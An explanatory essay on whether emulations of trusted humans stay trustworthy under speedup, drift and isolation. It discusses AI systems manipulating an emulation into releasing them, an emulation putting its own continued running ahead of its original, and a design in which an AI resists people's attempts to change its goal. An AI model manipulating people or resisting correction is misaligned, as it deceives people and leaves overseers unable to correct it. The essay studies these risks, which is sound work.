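# Are altered or accelerated emulations of trusted humans still trustworthy?

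## Emulations as alignment researchers, and what trusting one assumes

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. A team would scan the person's brain in fine detail, use the scan to build a model of its cells and connections, and run the model as software. This software, called an emulation, "em" or "upload", would reproduce the brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The person who supplied the brain is the original. Operators could copy and store an emulation, which they can't do with a living brain. They could also move it to faster hardware, where it could live through years of its own time (subjective time) in a few days. The speedup is how many times faster than a biological brain the emulation runs.

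Some researchers have suggested using emulations to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They would pick someone they trust, emulate that person, and rely on the emulation's work. But the emulation would live in conditions that no human has experienced. No one has emulated a human brain, so every claim about how an emulation would behave is based on either argument or extrapolation from living people.

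### Emulation and imitation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation of a brain gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but it need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a large language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no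 such memory.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue on the web forum LessWrong, the organiser asked whether one could train a very large AI model to predict neural activity instead of words. Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI risk), suspected that this would lose much of what makes a human mind easier to trust. The trained system might resemble a human in its inputs and outputs but work differently inside, and behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. The researcher known as davidad, whose plan for human uploading was the subject of the dialogue, largely agreed. Neural activity is better evidence than words about what generates behaviour, but a model that learns from examples still has to extrapolate beyond them, and how it does so depends on the biases of the learning method. But davidad argued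 that with data on the physical structure that does the brain's processing, one could deduce how the brain would respond, and those biases would no longer matter.

That advantage shrinks where data are missing. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that without recordings of a brain's neural activity, modellers must infer the missing parameters from structure alone, which leaves many of them undetermined. Single-cell recordings from humans come only from clinical settings and cover very small volumes. If a team fills the gaps by adjusting the model until it behaves like the original, that part of the model is an imitation again, with the weakness that Thiergart and davidad described.

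A project's name does not establish whether it is building an emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Their "digital twin" would learn to imitate neural activity, partly from scans that measure blood oxygen and flow, and would not be an emulation in the sense used here.

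As for emulation itself, Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring maps only for small animals such as worms and flies, while the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre. Even after a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system was released, Mineault (2026) told excited readers in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

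### The proposal

According to the organiser of the 2023 dialogue, making the future go well seems to require either slower AI progress or more productive alignment researchers. The appeal of davidad's plan was that uploading offers another option, which is to run the researchers faster. OpenAI had a similar plan at the time, to build an automated alignment scientist, but it would have started from an AI system. A mind of human origin might come with "a better alignment guarantee". Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) later presented emulation as a promising way to create "human-aligned software intelligence".

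Sandberg, who also took part in the dialogue, supported this hope by arguing that people know roughly how human minds work and many of the signs that something is wrong with one. An emulation that went wrong would therefore probably do so in recognisable ways. This depends on the emulation being human-like and not merely "humanish", Sandberg's word for a system that looks similar but works differently. Sandberg expected that experiments could determine which it is by checking whether the causes of a response in the emulation match those in the biological brain.

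The argument is much older than the dialogue. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon described emulations as "a relatively known quantity" compared with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. One benefit, according to her 2011 conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, is that existing knowledge of psychology could help people choose whom to emulate and design institutions for emulations before the technology exists.

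Salamon and Shulman also had an argument about time. In a race to build AGI, each competitor has a reason to skimp on safety. Suppose that the leader is four years ahead, which is the lead Salamon gives the United States in developing the atomic bomb. Suppose also that the leader reaches emulation first and has enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed. Then

4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

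in which to design safety measures before the nearest rival catches up. At a speedup of 100, which Salamon also mentions, the same lead is worth 400 years. Fast emulations would have another advantage when they experimented with AI programs. Computers would seem slower to them, so they could keep track of the programs more easily.

Early emulations might come nowhere near such speeds. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder (2026) estimates a limit of about five times human speed on current hardware. A detailed model has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all of the roughly 20,000 processors must finish one step before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At five times human speed, a four-year lead yields 20 subjective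 years. This estimate is a reason not to count on millennia of research from the first emulations, but Salamon's figure assumed abundant hardware, and faster machines or simpler brain models could later raise the limit.

Salamon did not think emulation was a safe place to stop. Emulated researchers could speed up the invention of AGI as well as work to make it safe. She said that emulations "have our values", but added that this had downsides and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

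### Three premises

To get from trust in a person to reliance on that person's emulation, one needs three premises:

1. The original is trustworthy.
2. The emulation is faithful to the original when it starts running.
3. The emulation stays trustworthy under the conditions in which people use it.

Knowing a person for years provides evidence for the first premise, but none about the quality of a scan and only weak evidence about how the person would cope with a thousandfold speedup. Even the first premise can be disputed. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts that human values are reliable outside familiar conditions.

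A person can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. Trusting someone's motives means being confident that, for example, they would not hide a flaw in a safety test to gain money or power. Trusting their judgement means being confident that they can tell a sound safety method from one that merely looks sound. Trusting their sanity means being confident that they will keep their grip on reality and not decide, for example, that their colleagues are plotting against them.

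Two commenters on the 2023 dialogue disagreed about whether alignment researchers would have good enough judgement. One thought it likely that a community of them, given a hundred years and no enhancement of their minds, could solve the alignment problem if it has a solution. The other guessed that they would spend the hundred years and then settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" that killed everyone. Neither suggested the researchers would mean harm. Both were guessing, with no comparable case to point to, but their disagreement shows why good motives in the person being emulated would not be enough.

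djbinder doubts that an emulation would deserve more trust than an AI system in the first place. Developers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model, and by the time emulation arrives they will have put far more work into aligning and testing such models. Sandberg's argument pulls the other way, since people have dealt with human minds for as long as there have been people. How much that experience is worth in the case of an emulation depends on how closely its mind, and its circumstances, match the ones that people have experience of.

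### Fidelity at the start

The dialogue gives an example of an emulation that would fall short as soon as it started running. Its organiser recalled davidad saying that an upload might resemble the patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting new memories after brain surgery for epilepsy. When a person learns, the connections between neurons change, a process called synaptic plasticity. Software that left out plasticity could use a person's existing knowledge and habits but could not add to them. In the comments, davidad confirmed that uploads made by any process known so far would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

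To test whether an emulation without plasticity could still do research, one commenter proposed the case of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist emulated on the way into the exam. The emulation might well score about the same as the medallist. Someone replied that the medallist had done most of the hard learning in the months of practice beforehand, and that an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten with the same defect would know a great deal of string theory but could not write groundbreaking new papers on it, because that requires building new knowledge on other new knowledge. Davidad thought an emulation's ability to do research without plasticity depended on whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces and solve each one separately, an idea known as factored cognition, and was unsure that they can. Davidad also did not think uploading would save the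 world even with working plasticity, which was partly why davidad stopped pursuing it.

An emulation that learned by slightly wrong rules would be harder to catch than one that could not form memories at all. djbinder separates the fast processes by which neurons signal to each other, over milliseconds and seconds, from the slow ones by which they change over hours and days. Scientists understand the fast processes fairly well, and these seem robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The slow processes depend on gene activity and protein production, and small chemical differences affect them. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and a change of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think.

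From this evidence, djbinder infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for change would probably be coherent but would diverge from the original, much as a person might after long exposure to a drug. Friends would recognise it, but its learning, emotional control and personality would differ. The evidence comes from living people, so applying it to emulations is an analogy. No one knows how large the errors in a real emulation would be, or whether they would resemble the effects of any known drug. But a wiring map leaves plenty of room for error because, as Mineault notes of the fly, it gives the number of connections between neurons without the exact strength or delay of each, which are needed even for the fast processes.

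The problem makes the second premise harder to check. Suppose the original's friends interview the emulation on its first day, and it passes because it has the right memories, jokes and opinions. If the fault lies in how the emulation learns, the interview won't reveal it, and it will appear after subjective weeks or months of work. By then an observer would struggle to tell a copying error from an ordinary human reaction to very strange circumstances. The initial copy therefore has to capture how the original would change, as well as what the original knows and wants on the day of the scan.

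### Drift, corruption and degradation

An emulation that learns correctly can still change for the worse, as the original person could, and it may have much longer to do so. Three kinds of change matter for trust, and each requires different checks.

Value drift is gradual change in what a mind cares about, whether or not the mind approves of the change. An emulation might begin its work out of concern for people alive today and, many subjective years later, care mainly about the beauty of its theories. Drift is not always bad, since living people's values also change and some people become kinder.

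Value corruption is a change in values that the earlier person, on careful reflection, would reject as a mistake or as manipulation. For example, an AI system under study might give an emulation one persuasive argument after another until the emulation felt a duty to release the AI. The original person, shown the whole sequence, would call it manipulation. The emulation might be happy with its new view, so asking whether it endorses its values would not reveal the problem.

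Degradation is a loss of sanity, judgement or mental flexibility, and it can happen while values stay the same. An emulation might want safe AI as much as ever but be unable to give up a favourite method despite new evidence against it. Testing only its values would not reveal this problem.

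## Wei Dai's argument that human values are reliable only in familiar conditions

In two forum posts in December 2018, Wei Dai argued that people with good values may behave badly once their circumstances become strange enough. Dai was mainly writing about AI systems that do what their users want, and worried that the users might not be safe to obey. But the argument applies to anyone in very unfamiliar conditions, including an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

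### The argument

The first premise is that a machine learning system can do well on inputs like the examples it learned from and fail badly on others. One cause is distributional shift, a change from the conditions in which the system learned to conditions in which its behaviour is unknown. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. Another cause is adversarial examples, which are inputs that trigger a wrong response, often by design. According to AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Better design may not remove the problem. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that distributional shift is inevitable in general settings, and that no goal fixed in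 advance can deal with the resulting uncertainty.

The second premise is that human values come from a similar kind of system. Dai suggests seeing a person as a machine intelligence built partly from modules that resemble learned ones, and "designed" with little foresight. A person's gut instincts were also learned from a narrow set of data. If learned systems are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to differ. Philosophers make a related argument that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that gives us reason to doubt them, and Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* applies it to AI. That argument would make those values suspect even in everyday life, whereas Dai's only needs them to be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

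A person's good record is therefore evidence mainly about situations like those in the record. Dai calls the failures that might occur in unfamiliar situations "human safety problems" because they resemble known problems with AI systems.

The smaller the reliable region is, the more worrying this is. Dai used to think that people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning persuaded Dai that people probably behave sensibly only "in a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, with bad behaviour all around it. An emulation's operators could look for rare dangerous cases and avoid them, but if the reliable region is small, they would need a positive reason to trust the emulation in each new kind of situation.

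Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, but doubted that the comparison adds much to this, because the details of the problem and the available solutions seemed to him quite different in the two cases. Dai cites Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases in which some people exploited weaknesses in others. These cases show that human values can fail badly on Earth, among humans, at ordinary speed. They don't show how much more often values would fail in stranger conditions. Nobody has measured the range of conditions in which human values are reliable, and Dai has asked for research on how serious the problem is.

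Dai illustrated the argument in reply to a commenter who thought that a person's instincts were safe and their reflection dangerous. The commenter argued that someone's grand theory might require killing a whole class of people while their gut tells them that this is wrong. Dai asked the commenter to imagine playing a game on a very powerful future computer and discovering that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. He asked whether it is all right to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps, and whether saving still helps if the player never plans to resume. He also asked whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game, or in a second copy on the same computer. Leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because if the creatures don't matter, the player may be wasting resources that could do a lot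 of good elsewhere.

Few people would trust their gut feelings about these questions. An emulation would have to answer some of them about itself and its emulated colleagues, because operators could save, stop and copy them. The original person may have excellent instincts about killing, but those instincts developed in a world where no one could pause and restart a person.

### How an emulation's values might fail

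Dai describes several ways in which even well-meaning AI systems could push people outside the conditions where their values are reliable. First, the systems could give people power, or put them in new situations, so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. People might then get no answer from their values, or an essentially random one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Dai's posts for a newsletter, extended this to anyone who could suddenly think much faster. Such a person might become corrupt, or get so excited about new technologies that they develop them without seriously considering the consequences.

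A speedup would change the balance of power between an emulation and its operators. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation that operators checked once a week would be left alone for 7,000 subjective days, or about 19 years, at a time. But the emulation's moral development could speed up too. If a decision were due in nine hours, the emulation could think about it for a subjective year. So Dai's worry that power will grow faster than moral development applies most clearly if operators put a newly started emulation in charge of something important before it has had time to develop morally.

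The second way is to offer options that are irresistible to some part of a person's motivation. Dai's examples are stronger versions of video game and social media addiction. An emulation in a virtual world could have far more control over its surroundings than any gambler or gamer has now, and if its operators didn't check on it for an hour, it would have about six subjective weeks to develop a habit.

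The third is to produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI system could do this without bad intentions. If it sincerely tries to find out what a person most wants, it will test many ideas on them, and Dai points out that this amounts to searching for adversarial examples. An emulation doing alignment research might have to spend subjective decades reading arguments from AI systems. A longer search is more likely to turn up an argument that fools the emulation, though the emulation would also have more time to find the mistake.

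If another AI system were trying to manipulate the emulation, Dai thinks the attacker would have an advantage. The attacker can easily test whether an attack has worked, because the target either adopts the new values or doesn't. The defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder. One defence is to cut off all outside contact, including contact with other people, who might be passing on an AI's messages. Dai thinks this would work but would have a serious drawback, because people need outside contact to develop morally.

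### The emulation in a safe environment

Dai's example of someone safer than a living human is an emulation living with other humans in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. There it would avoid harmful distributional shifts, and powerful agents in the physical world couldn't manipulate it. Dai calls such a person an idealised human. The emulation might have exactly the same brain as the original and be safer only because of its environment. Another commenter noted that it would keep all the original's vulnerabilities, which would matter again if anyone took it out of that environment, and that an inaccurate emulation might make worse decisions than a real person.

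So Dai's argument is not an objection to emulation itself, or necessarily to speeding it up. If an emulation's companions and surroundings ran at the same speed as it did, a speedup would not change its daily life. Only its dealings with the physical world, which would seem almost frozen, would be unfamiliar. Whether a small virtual community would stay healthy for centuries is a separate question that has to be judged partly from evidence about isolated groups of living people.

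Dai's posts use the idealised human in a hybrid proposal for AI design. Designers would give an AI a final goal that refers to what a group of idealised humans would want in reflective equilibrium, meaning after they had revised their principles and judgements until these fit together. Emulating this group for long enough to find out would take too much computation, so the designers would also give the AI a hint that it can serve the final goal for now by learning from living people. If those people later became corrupt, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what the idealised group would want.

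In discussion with Shah, Dai added that the AI should not wait for living people to contradict one another before it does this, since they might all become corrupt in the same way. It should also resist living people's attempts to change its final goal. That would protect the goal from corrupt users, but it would also protect any mistake the designers made in describing the idealised group.

In this proposal the emulations mostly serve as a standard, and the AI may only ever estimate what they would say. An emulated alignment researcher's job, however, would largely be to think about unfamiliar and possibly manipulative AI systems. Operators could give the researcher a familiar house and friends, but the questions would still come from outside. Dai raised a similar problem about AI systems that consult humans. In a comment that Issawiki quotes, Dai compares a human to "a really badly designed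 AI" that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. A powerful AI seeking such a human's approval would have to break a strange decision into smaller questions that the human could safely answer. If it did this badly, the questions could corrupt the human. Operators who send work to a protected emulation would face the same difficulty.

Shah preferred to gradually expand what AI systems do, so that people have time to work out what they want, and to require a lot of deliberation before anything with a large impact. For emulations, this would mean raising the speed and difficulty of the work in steps. This gradual approach would help if the emulation showed signs of trouble before it did serious harm.

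### Explicit reasoning as a safeguard

Shah thought the analogy between people and machine learning was weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly and often know what they don't know, so they should be able to notice when they face something like an adversarial example. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but saw no obvious reason to expect the same of careful reasoning.

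Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with. But it can often be wrong in the meantime, and perhaps only a small fraction of people are good enough at it to get there. Persuasive but wrong arguments are its adversarial examples. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. This fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants to believe a conclusion, or when someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai thought the check often protects people from other people, but doubted that it would withstand a much more powerful manipulator. Even when it works, people who notice they are confused about their values may still not know what to do.

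Shah accepted, on balance, that wrong but persuasive arguments are a danger, but added that human reasoning has coped with environments far from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs very close to the ones they learned from. This is the best evidence against the idea that people behave sensibly only in a narrow range of conditions, since humans have already gone through one enormous distributional shift. But they did so over many generations, in large societies where others could criticise their mistakes. An emulation would have plenty of time, but it would have that criticism only if its operators provided enough independent companions.

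### Choosing which experiences to have

A sheltered emulation might also be a poor judge of anything outside its shelter. Shah at first said that in many circumstances real people in a situation would be more trustworthy than idealised people reasoning about it from afar. Shah's example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding as an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but he apparently learned something from the experience.

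Christiano answered that idealisation is meant to let people choose whatever experiences they believe are best for reaching correct views, instead of the ones that technology and competition force on them. Dai agreed that the idealised person can take on strange inputs when ready for them. Shah then withdrew the objection.

This reply works well for a person with no deadline. Alignment researchers in a race would have one, although a large speedup would make it less pressing. The reply also relies on the emulation to judge when it is ready, and Dai's later post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* lists this among the judgements that people may get wrong. Dai writes there that people may innocently misjudge which exotic experiences are safe, how to modify themselves, or whom to have around them.

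Christiano conceded that idealisation might unavoidably "break" a person in other ways. Vladimir Slepnev had pointed out that an idealised human might conclude that they are probably in a simulation, and behave differently as a result. An emulation would know that its surroundings are virtual, but it might also suspect that the physical world its operators describe is part of a test. It might then try to please whoever it imagined was running the test instead of solving the problem in front of it.

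Dai's own worry was that an idealised human might selfishly serve its own interests instead of the living human's. If the original strongly wants to stay alive, a faithful emulation would have the same wish, but "I" would now mean the emulation. It might therefore put its own continued running ahead of the original's life without any change in its values. A more accurate scan wouldn't remove the wish to survive, because that wish would come from the original. The discussion produced no remedy for either problem.

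### Whether values can be wrong

Another commenter questioned whether human values can have adversarial examples at all. An image classifier that calls a cat a dog is wrong because the picture shows a cat. The commenter saw no similar independent standard by which a person's values could be wrong about what the person values. Faced with two completely alien situations, the commenter expected to be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random. If someone later persuaded the commenter to prefer one, it would probably be by teaching the commenter more about it.

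Dai had no formal answer but thought that some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child, or can justify with a deep philosophical argument, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. The judgments that a person's values produce in an utterly strange situation may be more like the effect of the cosmic ray, and it seems wrong to treat them as what the person really wants. On the point about knowledge, Dai said that people apply their values to mental models of the world, so anything that makes those models inaccurate can misdirect the values. For example, an ineffective charity might appeal to the part of the brain that judges whether one is helping others, without helping them much.

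When deciding whether to trust an emulation, one can avoid much of this dispute by asking only whether the original person, after careful thought, would judge the change to be a corruption of their values. This test doesn't require knowing which values are objectively correct, but it is only as reliable as the original's reflection, which Dai also doubts.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai lists ways someone's preferences may already differ from their true values, assuming people can be wrong about their own values. They might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. Dai also thinks that morality is largely a status game, and that people rarely discuss this because admitting it lowers their status. If so, the values of a well-respected person may depend partly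 on what their community rewards, and an emulation of them would have a different community.

Dai asks whether the errors people make in unfamiliar conditions correct themselves. Christiano had argued that an AI that accepts correction doesn't need to understand its overseer perfectly, because it will want its understanding to improve. Dai replied that the overseer's own mistakes might not shrink in the same way. One commenter guessed that they would if people were careful enough about how they reason, but that carelessness in some respects could still be fatal. Another worried that each step might look reasonable to the people taking it, while the final result would horrify those who took the first one. Over subjective centuries, an emulation would become more trustworthy if it corrected its errors, but less trustworthy if those errors made it less willing to hear criticism.

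### Power over others

Dai mostly worries that good values will fail in strange conditions, whereas Roger Dearnaley (2023) argues in *3. Uploading* that ordinary human values are not good enough to begin with. Uploads are not aligned with humans, or with one another, because humans are not aligned with other humans. Having human desires is different from wanting other people's desires to be fulfilled. Dearnaley points out that if people were reliably aligned with one another, they would never have needed locks or police. A truly aligned agent, which Dearnaley compares to an angel, would have no self-interest at all.

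Laws and institutions keep people with ordinary abilities under control, but uploads could run faster, copy themselves and perhaps improve their own minds. Dearnaley therefore rejects uploading as a solution to the alignment problem and thinks people would first need aligned superintelligent AI to police the uploads. That would defeat the purpose of emulating researchers to make AI safe.

A comment that Issawiki quotes gives a reason a faithful copy might go wrong. People may be friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and they often become less friendly when they no longer need that cooperation. If so, a copy of a friendly person would turn unfriendly as it gained power, even if no one manipulated it and it never modified itself. The original's years of decent behaviour would be weak evidence of how the copy would behave, because the original always needed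 other people's cooperation.

The evidence here comes from living people, mainly autocrats, who Dearnaley admits may be a biased sample. Many of them fought for power, and a researcher whom colleagues chose for emulation might be different. Dearnaley is also describing a society of uploads that compete to enhance themselves. A few emulations confined to secure computers, and able only to send out research for others to check, would have much less power. A commenter on Dearnaley's post suggested going further, by monitoring and editing an upload until it was better aligned than an unfamiliar neural network could be. The commenter called this dystopian and would accept it only if humanity's survival depended on it.

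Dai came closest to a verdict on emulating trusted people in a 2025 exchange with Cole Wyeth, a researcher who hopes to use emulations for alignment. Wyeth asked why it should be fatal if some uploads fail to work out exactly what they should want, since many living people fail too. At worst, Wyeth suggested, the first few batches could be chosen for their philosophical competence. Dai feared that people would do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, or waste most of what those resources could achieve. Dai thought careful selection would help, but that people might object that the chosen group didn't represent them. Dai also asked why the first uploads would upload everyone else once they had power.

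Dai's own plan is to pause AI development until people have solved metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well. They would then build an AI assistant that is extremely good at philosophy. Dai called uploading carefully selected people "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier", partly because power corrupts and partly because people might converge on selfish values, or such values might even be correct.

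Wyeth shared the fear of terrible outcomes but thought good government of an emulation society could prevent them. Losing 10 or 20 per cent of the future's potential value worried Wyeth much less than everyone dying. Wyeth also doubted that anyone could sustain a very long pause, because the controls would have to become stricter as computing got cheaper. Nor did Wyeth have any idea how to build Dai's philosophical assistant safely unless it was effectively an upload. Dai would try to build one only after a pause of at least several decades, and probably only after enhancing human intelligence. Emulating trusted people looks worse than Dai's plan, but that comparison is of little use if the world can't wait that long.

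## Running fast for a long time, alone or in a small group

A speedup gives an emulation more subjective time in each calendar year, makes the outside world seem slower, and leaves the emulation with fewer people who live at its pace. These effects can occur separately. An emulation at ordinary speed could live for centuries in good company, while one at 10,000 times human speed could go a subjective year without hearing from anyone if its operators were away for an hour.

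The table shows how long some outside events would last for an emulation at different speedups. The first speedup is djbinder's estimate of the limit on current hardware.

| Outside event | 5 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-second reply | 5 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 17 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| One-hour meeting | 5 hours | 4 days | 42 days | 1.1 years |
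| One week without contact | 5 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years | 192 years |

Emulations that run at the same speed can talk to each other normally if their hardware is close together. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which would feel like a tenth of a second to them.

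### Drifting away from the original

Wyeth's exchange with Dai took place under Wyeth's post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), which separates two claims about an emulation's loyalty. "Weak upload sufficiency" means that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If its own basic needs were met, it would protect the original from danger, even if it became more powerful than everyone else. "Strong upload sufficiency" means that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, acting purely on what the original wanted before the upload. Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not others.

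Wyeth concedes that someone could break even the weak kind of loyalty by running an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything else "until it goes insane". Wyeth thinks any basically competent plan would avoid this, but doesn't argue the point, having never seen a solid argument against it. Companions running at the same speed would make the emulation less isolated, but it would still have to live through the extra years.

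Wyeth is less confident about those years. Unless someone acted to prevent it, an emulation would tend to drift away from its original's state of mind, and it would have to keep studying the original to know what she wanted. At 1,000 times human speed there would be little to study, because the original would live through less than nine hours in each of the emulation's years. Wyeth suspects that in most cases strong loyalty would eventually decay into the weak kind, or perhaps something worse. That would be a serious loss for alignment research. An emulation that cared a little about its original wouldn't want her dead, but it might skip a tedious check, or defend a theory because it had spent two centuries on it.

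A commenter expected a fast copy to diverge quickly, since even ten years at normal speed had changed the commenter's own values. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so the change isn't necessarily bad. The commenter thought this endorsement was mostly worthless, roughly guessing that 70 per cent of it is a tautology, because people judge their new values by those same values, and 20 per cent is the habit of justifying past decisions. Only the last 10 per cent reflects changes that the earlier person would have approved of if asked in advance. The commenter could also easily imagine becoming, over hundreds of years, someone they would now find horrifying.

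Wyeth answered that adult minds are much more stable than children's, and that it was hard to imagine hating one's past self enough to let him die. The second point supports only the weak claim. The commenter has the better argument about endorsement, since a manipulated emulation would also approve of its new values. But the earlier person's approval isn't a perfect test, since that person hasn't learned what the later one knows. Showing the earlier person the reasons for the change as well as the result would be more informative. Operators who had kept a saved state could try this, though the emulation restored from it might be persuaded by the same bad argument.

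Hanson is less worried about drift, arguing in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that people should let digital minds' values change in roughly the same ways, and by roughly the same amount, as biological humans' values would have changed without them. Digital minds may change that much in far less calendar time, but Hanson doesn't think this makes the change worse. Strict controls to prevent it could amount to slavery, and biological humans might suffer if the digital minds later overthrew them.

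This is a reasonable standard for a civilisation, but a poor one for a research team. Suppose a bishop in 1026 had commissioned a thousand-year study of how to make a powerful machine serve good ends. The people who finished it in 2026 might be happy with their values, but the bishop would be appalled. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would finish such a study in a year, while the person who commissioned it was still in office. Hanson also thinks cultures go wrong when they have little variety and face little pressure from competitors. A handful of emulations on a secure server would have very little of either.

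### How much living adults change

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses data from two German surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, roughly from age 28 to 46. The other covered 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016, roughly from age 21 to 45, though only 22 per cent gave answers spanning the whole period. In both surveys, people on average came to care more about others and stability, and less about personal success. The activists' largest change was in their average rating of social order, politeness and respect for tradition, which rose by about half a point on a nine-point scale in 18 years.

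Averages can hide people who change in opposite directions. Between 42 and 55 per cent of the variation in ratings came from individuals giving different answers at different times. But steady trends over the years explained at most about 10 per cent of the variation, so much of the rest may have been passing moods, temporary circumstances or careless answers. These people drifted only a little, and mostly in directions that an operator would welcome.

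Personality changes too. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panels from four countries, with 166,971 participants. They estimated that between the ages of 15 and 90, average conscientiousness rises by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another), while extraversion falls by about three-quarters of one. They also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents expected personality to change less than almost anything else on the list, but it changes about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction. A colleague who vouches for how someone will turn out after 50 years is probably also underestimating how much that person's personality will change.

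It isn't clear how to extend these results to subjective centuries. If the activists' ratings of order and tradition kept rising at the same rate, they would reach the top of the scale after about another hundred years. But in the general population, values had largely settled by the late forties, and if that continued, an emulation of a 50-year-old might hardly drift. People in their late forties usually have settled lives as well, though, unlike an emulation that has just lost its body, its job and most of its friends.

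Operators could make an emulation more likely to stay trustworthy by choosing someone who cares very strongly about the right things. According to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, the values a person considers highly important are much more stable than those they consider less important. This would help only if the original's strongest values were good, since strongly held bad values would presumably last longer too.

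Even very long studies cover much less than a century. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) followed up Scottish schoolchildren after 63 years, and only 174 of the original 1,208 took part. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed would live through 63 years in 23 days.

### Isolation

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern compares emulations to people in a chamber from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, where a year passes inside for every day outside. If scientists used one, Gwern writes, they couldn't leave or send a message until the year was up, so someone who needed a missing document or whose laptop broke might lose months. Worse, people are bad at criticising their own ideas, so without outsiders to argue with, they could spend the year on an approach that doesn't work or on reinventing something standard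 in another field. Taking colleagues along would help, but a group can talk itself into a mistake. Gwern expects that academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would almost certainly waste their time.

Gwern thinks emulations could avoid most of this. They could send messages whenever they liked. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second would take over six minutes for them, but that is much better than waiting up to a year. They could work on something else in the meantime, or slow down to ordinary speed if they had nothing useful to do. They also wouldn't age biologically, and many could run at once.

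Gwern is mainly interested in whether fast minds would be productive, but the argument also bears on whether their judgement would stay sound. The most important of these escapes is outside contact, but operators might cut it off to prevent manipulation, as Dai suggested, or to stop an emulation from leaking dangerous research, which would leave the emulation isolated again.

In an online discussion about modifying uploads, one commenter wondered how long stretches of subjective time and relative isolation would affect an upload's mental health. Another replied that this probably wouldn't be a problem, because human foragers lived in small bands, and anyone with the hardware to run one upload very fast could run a small group instead. The first commenter worried that an organisation with only just enough hardware might upload one person alone and accept the psychological effects. The other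 answered that this upload wouldn't be running much faster than a human, so it could talk to living people.

This answers the fear of solitary confinement well, but it is less convincing about centuries in the same small group. Foragers met and married people from neighbouring bands, and their own band changed over a lifetime as children were born and old people died. Members of a fixed group of ten emulations could spend 300 years with the same nine companions, repeating the same arguments.

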